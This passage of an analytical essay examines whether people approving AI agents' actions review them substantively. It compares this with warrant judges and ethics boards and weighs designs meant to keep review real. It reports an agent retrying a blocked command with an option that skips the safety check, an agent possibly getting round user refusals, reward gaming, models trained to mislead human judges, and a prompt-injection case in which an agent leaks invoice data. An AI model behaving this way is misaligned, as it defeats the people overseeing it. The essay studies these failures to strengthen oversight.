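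The 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked, yet it is well below the 59.6% for people who answered every request. More approvals after an "ask" rule are therefore probably not just a result of the strictest people choosing "never" and seeing no prompt. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already protected themselves, but Yan's data can't confirm this, and people in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

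The comparison is weaker because 19 of the 35 people in the rules group were not randomly assigned. Yan recruited them after the initial random assignment. The result is similar without them, as the remaining 16 blocked 25 percentage points less than people who answered every request (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). But equal random assignment would normally have put more than 16 of 94 people in the rules group. The application may have assigned people to the other groups more often, or people may have given up more often when they had to write rules first. This problem does not affect the 59.6% and 53.9%, because the group that answered every request and the group helped by a model were both fully randomised.

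### Why the two catch rates can both be right

The catch rates in the two experiments differ by 46 percentage points. Several design differences could have contributed to this gap, and the data give some idea of how much.

Session length explains little of the gap in catch rates between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so the fairest comparison is with Anthropic's testers early in a session. Those testers caught about 17%, which narrows the gap by only about three points.

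The rarity of bad requests could matter more. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session, while more than a third of the requests to Yan's first group were bad. The radiologists who found 70% of cancers in the clinic found 88% when half the cases showed cancer. A similar effect here would close perhaps 20 points of the gap, but the effect may differ because approving commands may not be like reading mammograms.

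Wording is another likely cause. Someone who reads "Read your private messages" knows what they are being asked to approve, whereas a dangerous shell command may look much like a harmless one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts give more information mainly for file edits, where they show the changes, and for whole plans. Anthropic describes its participants as professional testers, which does not establish how well they could read shell commands.

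Severity should have had the opposite effect. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while the worst that Yan's assistant could do was lose a timesheet or embarrass the user. If people are more likely to refuse serious requests, the other causes must be stronger than the gap suggests. But neither group faced real harm, and Yan's participants may have found it easier to imagine a stranger reading their messages than to care about files in a test environment.

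Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and the approval prompts interrupted it. The testers' situation is closer to how people use coding agents.

A single experiment could separate most of these causes. Everyone would do the same coding task and answer the same 60 prompts, apart from the features that the experimenter varied. One of the prompts would be a test command, and the experimenter would randomise four things independently:

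- whether the test command is the only bad request or one of 24
- whether prompts show raw commands or plain descriptions
- whether the test command would do minor or serious damage
- whether it comes at the 10th prompt or the 55th

Everyone would answer 60 prompts, so quick clickers would be equally common among people who saw the test command early and people who saw it late. Refusals of harmless prompts would give the false refusal rate. Each factor divides the whole sample in half, so about 500 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 15% and 25%. Anthropic had twice that many people. Testing whether the factors reinforce one another would take more people, as would repeating the test on developers' own projects.

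### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a looser arrangement than a permission prompt, in which the agent continues unless its supervisor objects. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, doing the other eight. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

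On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. They did better when supervising on ten designs, worse on two and equally well on four. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so the results for single designs are rough.

Much of this success may be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the manipulations on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table averages the results for these two groups separately.

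| | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven designs that Operator avoided alone | 90% | 98% |
| Five designs that Operator asked about | 33% | 54% |

Supervisors therefore did well mainly where the agent didn't need their help. On the five designs where the decision came back to them, they accepted the manipulation almost half the time. People working alone did worse, and Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisors' caution. Supervisors often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't noticed any manipulation.

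Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons for a choice, because the screen showed only its actions. The use of recordings probably narrowed attention further, since participants could not open other pages. A permission prompt for a single command has a similar effect, because it shows the action the agent chose and usually no alternatives.

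### What software practitioners say they do

Surveys show how people divide their attention among requests, though they cannot measure catch rates. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another objected that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

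This is some of the most direct evidence that individual people's review declines, although it depends on memory. It also suggests that the decline is selective. Among survey respondents, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Over 60% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If people do act this way, an average approval rate doesn't show the large difference between routine and alarming requests. Anthropic's result casts doubt on whether they do, because its testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, although they were not working with their own data.

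Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not reliably more careful about its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance. Someone may read every line the agent writes and still miss a command that sends a password elsewhere, because the command does not appear in the code.

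Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to check because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had other protections in place or been more honest about their habits.

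The sample also has problems. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 that people, or possibly bots, had completed suspiciously fast. Participants could earn $6, which attracts careless answers. "Without close review" also includes a quick glance at a command the developer knows well, so these figures don't measure mistakes.

People may be poor judges of how well they review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects in an agent's code, none of which the available tests revealed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they failed and 10.8 minutes on those where they succeeded, though the difference may partly reflect the time it takes to find and fix a defect.

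In the same experiment, seeing the agent fail may have made people more alert, but only briefly. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed its tests. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The effect needs a larger test, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the catch rate across all tasks was about 40% both before and after a visible failure.

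Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from achieving the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A catch rate counts each of those refusals as a success, even if the agent later got around it.

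## Where the comparison with courts and boards holds and where it fails

Of the three older institutions, Utah's warrant system is most like a permission prompt. In both, one person reads the request on a screen, hears from nobody else and can approve it in seconds. Surveillance court judges, by contrast, have staff lawyers to help them, and ethics boards usually ask for changes before they approve anything.

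| | Warrants in Utah | Surveillance court | Research ethics boards | Permission prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per reviewer | About 281 in under three years | About 23 a year (257 drafts, 11 judges) | About 90 items per meeting at six centres in the 1990s | Dozens or hundreds a day |
| Time for review | No fixed limit; the median is three minutes | Normally at least a week from the first draft | Weeks in total, but often only minutes of discussion | No limit, but the agent waits |
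| Standard | Probable cause | Usually probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Federal rules on risk, benefit, choice of participants and consent | Mostly what the user wants |
| Who supplies the facts | The officer, under oath | The government, which also answers questions from staff | The researcher | The agent, though the user can check files |
| Who argues against | Nobody | Rarely, an outside lawyer | Nobody has that job, but members may object | Nobody |
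| What refusal costs the applicant | A rewrite, or a wait for another judge | A rewrite, and perhaps an unwelcome legal ruling | Weeks of delay | Nothing for the agent; delay for the user |
| Whether the reviewer gains from approval | Not directly, but judges deal with the same officers again | Not directly | Some boards need fees, and hospitals need research income | Yes, because the user's own work moves on |
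| After a bad approval | Courts rarely exclude the evidence | The target usually never finds out | The board can suspend the study | The user can undo some actions but not others |

### A hundred prompts a day

The average Utah judge in the study handled 281 applications, roughly two a week. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turn off approval because they would otherwise face "hundreds of prompts per session". A developer who answered 100 prompts a day would pass the average judge's total on the third day, and the total for all of Utah's judges in the study after about 335 working days.

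If a person spent three minutes on each of those 100 prompts, as a Utah judge typically does, the reviews would take five hours a day. At ten seconds each, they would take 17 minutes. Ten seconds might be enough for a one-line command if the line made clear what the command would do.

The developer also has to find bad requests among many more good ones. Suppose one warrant application in ten is bad, but only one prompt in a thousand. The judge would then see a bad application about every five weeks, and the developer would see a bad prompt every two weeks. Although the developer would see bad requests more often, the research on rare targets suggests that they would be much easier to miss because they make up a smaller share of the total.

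Low volume does not guarantee careful reading, as Utah's short reviews show. Cutting a developer's prompts from 100 a day to 15, about the daily load in Utah's busiest district, might reduce fatigue without making the developer read the remaining 15.

### What carries over

A judge reviewing a warrant application and a user approving an agent's action both depend on the applicant's account. The judge who approved the search of Breonna Taylor's home could not tell from the affidavit that part of it was false, and a user cannot tell from `npm test` what the script will do. An agent's requests are also harder to judge because they arrive one step at a time, while an affidavit sets out the whole case for a search. Reading a settings file and contacting an outside server may each be harmless, but together they could leak a password. The conventional approval screen in the user study for *When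 a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows none of the agent's earlier actions.

A judge reviewing a warrant application and a person approving an agent's action both hear only one side. Courts have to accept this because a search must be kept secret from the suspect. Secrecy is usually unnecessary when an agent asks to delete a colleague's files, so developers could remove much of the one-sidedness by having the agent ask the colleague or having a second model argue against the deletion.

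Approval is also the easier answer for both judges and users. But reviewers who give prior approval don't have to choose the easier answer. Ethics boards ask most applicants for changes, although many of those changes concern only wording.

Electronic warrants are a closer parallel because they made requests easier. *On Warrants & Waiting* (Pearl, 2023) reports that officers like them because they no longer have to appear before a magistrate. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the effort of going to a judge used to discourage officers from seeking warrants on weak evidence. If so, an agent that can request approval without effort is likely to send many weak requests.

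But the evidence for this effect is thin. Utah's judges refused about the same share of first submissions as judges did in the 1980s study, when officers usually appeared in person. Utah's officers submitted over 50% more applications in January 2020 than in 2017, but they were using the electronic system throughout. De Figueiredo and colleagues also note a 2019 state law that required police to get a warrant for data held by email providers, phone companies and social media firms, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

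### What is worse for agents

A judge has no direct stake in a search, but a developer who approves a command gets the task finished sooner. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not also benefit from its output. The conflict is milder when the developer would also suffer from a mistake, such as one that damages files on their own computer. It is worse when an employee gets credit for fast work and the company's customers would bear the loss.

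The standard is also harder to apply because nobody has written it down. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. A user may not realise that the old branches on the remote server matter until the agent asks to delete them. An approval prompt can therefore help users work out what they want, whereas a warrant application does not do this for a judge. But an unwritten standard makes decisions hard to audit. De Figueiredo and colleagues could compare approved warrants with the legal test for probable cause, but an auditor of agent approvals would often have to ask the user what the task was meant to include.

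While it is working, an agent loses nothing when a reviewer refuses its request. In the threshold model of deterrence, an applicant with nothing to lose keeps asking unless the reviewer catches every bad request. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's command to release software failed a safety check. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, and the automated reviewer blocked the second attempt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does.

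A refusal may be only a minor setback for a police officer, as it is for an AI agent. Court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge who has already read and refused a warrant can check the corrected version quickly. But the officer still has to rewrite the application and may lose the judge's trust, while an agent can produce another request in seconds.

### What is better for agents

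Software can record every request an agent makes, including refused ones, whereas Utah's courts don't keep refused warrant requests. An agent's log also records its actions, which an auditor can compare with its messages to the user. The log can't show whether the user read the approval prompt.

A developer can often try a command on a copy of the project first, but police can't search a house on a trial basis. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) argues that a written account can lead a reviewer to approve bad code, but the results of running the code cannot. A trial run would help reviewers catch hidden damage such as a deleted file, but it would help less with an email, because the harm depends on how the recipient reacts.

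Many mistakes by agents are reversible. If an agent spoils a file under version control, the user can restore it, so approving a bad request may waste only a few minutes. A mistaken police raid can kill someone. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a count of at least 81 civilians and 13 officers who died in forced-entry raids between 2010 and 2016. But users can't take back a password that an agent leaks, and a database it deletes may be gone for good. Approval prompts are most valuable for those actions, yet a typical prompt looks the same whether or not the user could undo the result. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

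Planted tests are also easier to run for AI agent approvals, because an experimenter only has to swap one prompt. A similar test of judges would need fictitious affidavits and the courts' cooperation.

Finally, a company can retrain its agent and change how every copy behaves, whereas a police chief has to train officers one group at a time and can't be sure the lesson will stick. Retraining could make bad requests rarer, or it could make them harder to recognise.

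### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe how approvals could make an agent harder to oversee without anyone intending it. A tired user accepts a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training on these successes leads the agent to write more confident summaries and simpler plans, which the next tired user finds easier to accept without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and offer no experiment that shows the whole loop.

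The definition of a rubber stamp helps to show when the loop would do harm. Suppose training gives the agent a reward of 1 for each approved request and 0 for each refused one. A good request earns 1 − *f* on average, where *f* is the false refusal rate. A bad one earns 1 − *c*, where *c* is the catch rate. The advantage of making a good request is therefore

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *f*

A rubber stamp refuses bad requests at the same rate (*c*) as good ones (*f*), so the agent can't learn from its approvals which requests are good. In Yan's experiment, people who answered every request refused 59.6% of bad requests and 5.9% of good ones, a difference of about 54 points. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of bad requests. If they refused 3% of good ones, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse all requests, the difference would be only about 11 points.

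The wording of a request could easily matter more than that. If a reassuring description cut a bad request's chance of refusal from 60% to 14%, the request's average reward would rise from 0.40 to 0.86. Training would then favour the reassuring description, even though the action would be just as bad.

#### What companies have learned from users' reactions

Companies already train coding tools on what users accept. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so making a suggestion raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained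 model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This is the threshold model with *g* = 0.75 and *L* = 0.25. An agent may lose nothing when it is refused during a task, but its developer can penalize refusals in training. The result also resembles Clarke's account of government lawyers who don't file applications they expect to lose. But the Tab model learned what users would accept, which matches what is right only if users judge well.

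Cursor also retrains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions, sometimes releasing a new version after only five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have made far fewer edits. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to exploit the way a company scores users' reactions. However, the users were reacting to edits rather than answering permission prompts, and Composer learned to ask more questions, not to make requests that were easier to approve.

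*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem in developing a conversational model. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. It also favoured flattery, because people tend to give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye. The developers did not train directly on these predictions, but still used them to help rank possible answers.

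#### Whether training makes bad requests more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about a story or write short programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. After this training, human judges approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers about 24 points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often.

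ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the story experiment. The software had shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The critics restored the stories, switched to a newer model and changed how it was prompted. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the sign of cheating disappeared. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

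The critique fits the calculation above, because a reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones is like a reviewer with *c* equal to *f*. A model trained on that reward can learn only to persuade. The critics accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play prosecutors in historical London trials. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how far a juror, played by another model, moved towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every trial with a sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one. A stricter reviewer might therefore get more false claims from an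 agent, unless training penalises them. But people might respond differently from a model juror, and an agent asking for permission usually has to finish a task as well as persuade a reviewer.

Some evidence also supports the first part of the loop, in which reviewers become easier to satisfy. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while their effort on detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise followed reviewers' experience more closely than the passage of time, which makes it less likely that better agents caused it. But the study does not establish which changes deserved approval, and experienced reviewers may have learned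 which ones needed few comments.

#### Officers who learn what judges accept

Police officers can also learn to write requests that get approved, and the stock paragraphs about informants in the 1980s study may be an example. De Figueiredo and colleagues did not measure whether officers write affidavits to get quick approval. A clear affidavit helps a careful judge find a weakness, just as a clear prompt helps a careful user, but standard wording can make a weak case look familiar.

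Police officers get less feedback than AI agents do. Utah's judges refused only about 2,100 first submissions in nearly three years, and one officer and perhaps a few colleagues learned from each refusal. Cursor collects far more reactions in a day, and each new version of Composer can apply the lessons for many users at once. A bad lesson could therefore spread much faster among agents than among officers, but it is also easier to correct. When Composer began avoiding risky edits, Cursor noticed the change in its data and altered the reward.

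## Measures meant to keep review substantive, and the evidence for each

People who think design can keep review substantive accept much of the evidence that reviewers stop reading, but blame reviewers' working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that software developers and employers could adopt, and expect no single one to be enough. They also point out that breaks, planted tests and audits can keep working after a reviewer's judgement has slipped, because these measures do not depend on that judgement at the moment of approval. Their list draws mainly on other fields and contains few figures on how much each measure helps. Some of the evidence from elsewhere concerns speed or preference, which matter less here than whether people catch more bad requests.

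### Keeping reviewers alert

Airports have used planted tests for many years. An X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Airports hope this will measure how often screeners catch threats, give them feedback and stop them from expecting every bag to be harmless.

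In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Planted images therefore measure a real skill, but screeners caught a larger share of them than of the real items, so the scores overstate how well screeners detect real threats.

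It is less clear that planted images make screeners more careful. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them. The catch rate on planted images rose to about 90% over the four years, perhaps because of training and experience, but screeners may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport might replace as few as 10% of them in a year. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

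A few tests per person are not enough to rank people. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

*k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching 0.8 required 159 images. By the last half-year, so many screeners scored near the maximum that even a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. An employer who wants to rank people therefore has to keep the tests difficult.

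If 3% of an agent's requests were tests, a person who answered 100 requests a day would see 100 tests in about 33 working days, while someone who answered ten a day would need over 330. Planted tests also take time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance. They can also mislead reviewers. Airport screeners, for example, may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no planted image, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests.

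Breaks and rotation are meant to limit fatigue. At the same airport, screeners usually moved to a different job at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study of screeners at work. When workload was high, their catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. This supports keeping periods of intense checking short, but it doesn't show how much a break restores performance. Rotation is harder when reviewing an agent's actions, because a colleague who takes over may not know what the original user wanted.

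Changing the look of a warning has more direct support. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, varying the warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the drop in refusals. Developers can do this with little effort. But people may get used to the variety over a longer period, and users who expect prompts to look different each time may find a fake one harder to spot.

### Giving reviewers better information

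An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit information the user needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

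The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six good requests and six bad ones. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated the consequence above the buttons. In the invoice case, reviewers were told that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

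| Approval screen | Catch rate | False refusals | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Access to the instruction and the raw log helped even without a summary, but the median decision then took more than twice as long as with the plainest screen. Stating the consequence seems to have saved some of that time and may also have raised the catch rate further, though that increase could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 requests both with and without the consequence statement.

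The results favour reserving such screens for the few actions that could do serious harm. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad, then at the rates in the table, replacing the plainest screen with the last one for every request would catch about three more bad requests, but it would also cause about 58 more false refusals and take nearly five more hours. The number of false refusals would probably be lower in practice, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad, which gave people reason to be suspicious. The gain in catches might also be smaller, since nobody made more than 12 decisions after practice, leaving little time for fatigue to set in.

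The stated consequence also has to be correct. The volunteers read correct statements, but in separate tests the software behind them detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers caught 75.8% of the detected violations and 45% of the rest, as with the plainest screen, they would catch about 72% overall. They would catch fewer if a reassuring but wrong statement made them less careful than no statement would. The software builds its record from the actions the agent took rather than from the agent's description of them. When part of the record is missing, it reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe.

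Reviewers could also hear from someone whose job is to object, as the surveillance court occasionally does when it appoints an outside lawyer. For an agent, a second model could present the best case for refusal. This remains a proposal, and it would help only if the objections distinguished bad requests from good ones. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, and an objector opposes 90% of bad requests and 10% of good ones, it will oppose 9 bad requests and 99 good ones. A reviewer will soon learn that most objections are wrong. An objector paid per objection would have a reason to oppose every request, and its objections would then not help the reviewer identify the bad ones.

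### Changing how reviewers decide

A reviewer who has to explain an approval must at least find something in the request to cite. In 2019 The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, and Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers wanted to require judges to highlight, copy or write down the part of a warrant application that showed probable cause. Brian King, a Democratic state representative, planned to sponsor a bill.

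Court officials objected that review time was the wrong measure and said they had seen no evidence of improper approvals. Judge Todd Shaughnessy called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". He said police sometimes file as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene with only a sentence or two changed, so a judge can sensibly skip to the new part. Steven Burton, who spoke for the defence lawyers, replied that a judge who approves a sound warrant without reading it is right only by coincidence.

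Utah does not appear to have adopted the idea. The search warrant rule in Utah Courts' *Rules of Criminal Procedure*, as printed in November 2026, still dates from 2014. Under that rule, a judge who finds probable cause must issue the warrant but does not have to explain the decision in writing. Judges approved about 10,000 warrants in the year before the proposal, so spending one extra minute on each to write an explanation would have taken them about 170 hours. If judges only had to copy a sentence from the affidavit, they could also do so without weighing it.

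Some rules already require judges to make a specific finding. Under Utah's rule, a judge who allows police to enter without announcing themselves must find that someone could quickly destroy the evidence or that notice could lead to physical harm. That rule was in force when one judge approved such a search in 46 seconds. Arizona's *Rule 2.6. Search Warrant Applications and Returns*, amended in 2024, also requires findings before an unannounced entry. It adds data collection on every warrant a judge issues, which could help researchers check whether judges make such findings carefully.

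Another approach is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, which should reduce anchoring. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them make their own choice before seeing the AI's. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Few staff might therefore keep such designs turned on if their employer let them choose.

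Having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal suits some actions better than others. An accounts clerk can read an invoice and type the amount due before seeing the payment the agent has prepared. This repeats part of the agent's work, so it is worthwhile only for large payments. A programmer can't usefully predict the exact command an agent will choose next, but could write down which files the agent should leave alone.

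Reviewers can approve a finished batch of work or a plan instead of each step. A batch lets people see related changes together, but one bad item is easy to miss in a long list. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but plan approval fails as a safeguard if the agent later departs from the plan.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should stop to ask whether its work is correct. They first watched eight people use agents to plan trips, fill shopping carts and process documents. The participants typically noticed a problem, went back through the history to find its cause, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. One participant would rather do the whole task alone than check each of the agent's steps.

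Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chose when to ask for a check, and 48 people used it to supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes. Compared with checking only at the end, checks along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. These results concern efficiency and do not establish that participants would have caught more harmful actions.

A cruder calculation than theirs shows the trade-off. Suppose each step takes *s* seconds and goes wrong with probability *q*, and each check takes *k* seconds. If the user checks every *n* steps, checking costs *k*/*n* seconds per step. A mistake forces the agent to redo about half a batch on average, which costs about *q* × *n* × *s*/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when

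*n* = √[2*k* / (*q* × *s*)]

If steps and checks each take 20 seconds, the user should check every ten steps when 2% of steps go wrong, and about every 63 when 0.05% do. Both figures assume that the agent can repair a mistake by redoing the work. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so someone should check it beforehand even if the agent is very reliable.

### Changing what reviewers gain

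Employers can assign approval of an agent's actions to someone who doesn't benefit from its work. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. An independent reviewer may know little about what the user wanted, however, so independent review suits payments, where a colleague can compare the request with an order, better than edits to a user's own draft.

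De Figueiredo and colleagues propose random audits of judges. Another judge could review an hour of decisions as they happen, or groups that include prosecutors and defence lawyers could review past warrants. The researchers cite experiments on tax compliance as evidence that people make more effort when they expect someone to check. Judges might respond differently from taxpayers, and they might be careful only during the hour when someone is watching. Random audits of past decisions would avoid the second problem.

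Such audits need not take long. Utah's judges received about 11,200 applications a year during the study. An audit of 2% would cover about 224, and at 20 minutes each it would take about 75 hours. If a judge wrongly approved 20 applications in a year, there would be a 33% chance that the audit included at least one of them, though the auditors would still have to recognise the mistake. A 10% audit would raise that chance to 88% and take about 373 hours.

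De Figueiredo and colleagues also suggest telling judges how long their reviews take and how they compare with other judges. Similar comparisons have changed household electricity use and voter turnout, but the researchers know of no experiment on judges. Their other ideas include compulsory review by a prosecutor or police chief for some warrants, judges who specialise in warrants, and panels for no-knock searches. Extra reviewers cost money and may rely on one another to catch mistakes. The researchers consider a stricter legal standard unlikely, and it would do little if judges still reviewed warrants in three minutes.

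Publishing catch rates would give institutions a reason to improve them. European Union rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold on planted images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. But judging screeners on small samples is unfair. If the threshold were 70%, a screener who catches 80% of threats on average would have about a 9% chance of scoring below it on 20 planted images by chance alone.

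#### How people can game the targets

Mitchell and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. A reviewer with a quota of refusals can meet it by refusing harmless requests and approving them on the second attempt. The reviewer then looks strict in the statistics, but the refusals delay work without stopping anything dangerous. Members of an ethics board could similarly meet a quota for required changes by correcting the wording of consent forms.

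Targets for review time are just as easy to meet, because a reviewer can open a request, do something else and come back to approve it. De Figueiredo and colleagues expect that a compulsory timer would make officers wait longer but might not make judges read more. Pressure to be quick can also do harm. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research on a public list of cases that US federal judges have left undecided for six months. The list makes judges decide faster, but probably reduces the quality of their decisions somewhat.

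Catch rates are harder to fake, but reviewers can raise them by refusing almost everything, so reports should also give the false refusal rate. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests, and managers can choose easy ones, so someone who doesn't benefit from a good score should write the tests and keep replacing them.

### A worked design

Suppose a small company's agent makes 70 file edits, sends 20 emails and pays 10 invoices on a typical day. If every action needed approval, someone would have to answer 100 requests. At 33 seconds each, the typical time with the consequence screen, that would take 55 minutes.

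The company can cut this number by sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The type of command is a poor guide to risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

| | Runs freely | Forbidden | Needs approval | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
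| Files | Reading; 68 edits in a shared folder that keeps earlier versions | Erasing earlier versions or changing the agent's own log | Two edits elsewhere | 2 |
| Email | 14 replies, without attachments, to people already in the conversation, if an automated reviewer allows them | Sending passwords or staff pay records | Six emails with attachments or new recipients | 6 |
| Invoices | Preparing payments | Adding suppliers or changing their bank details | Six routine payments in one list; four others separately | 5 |

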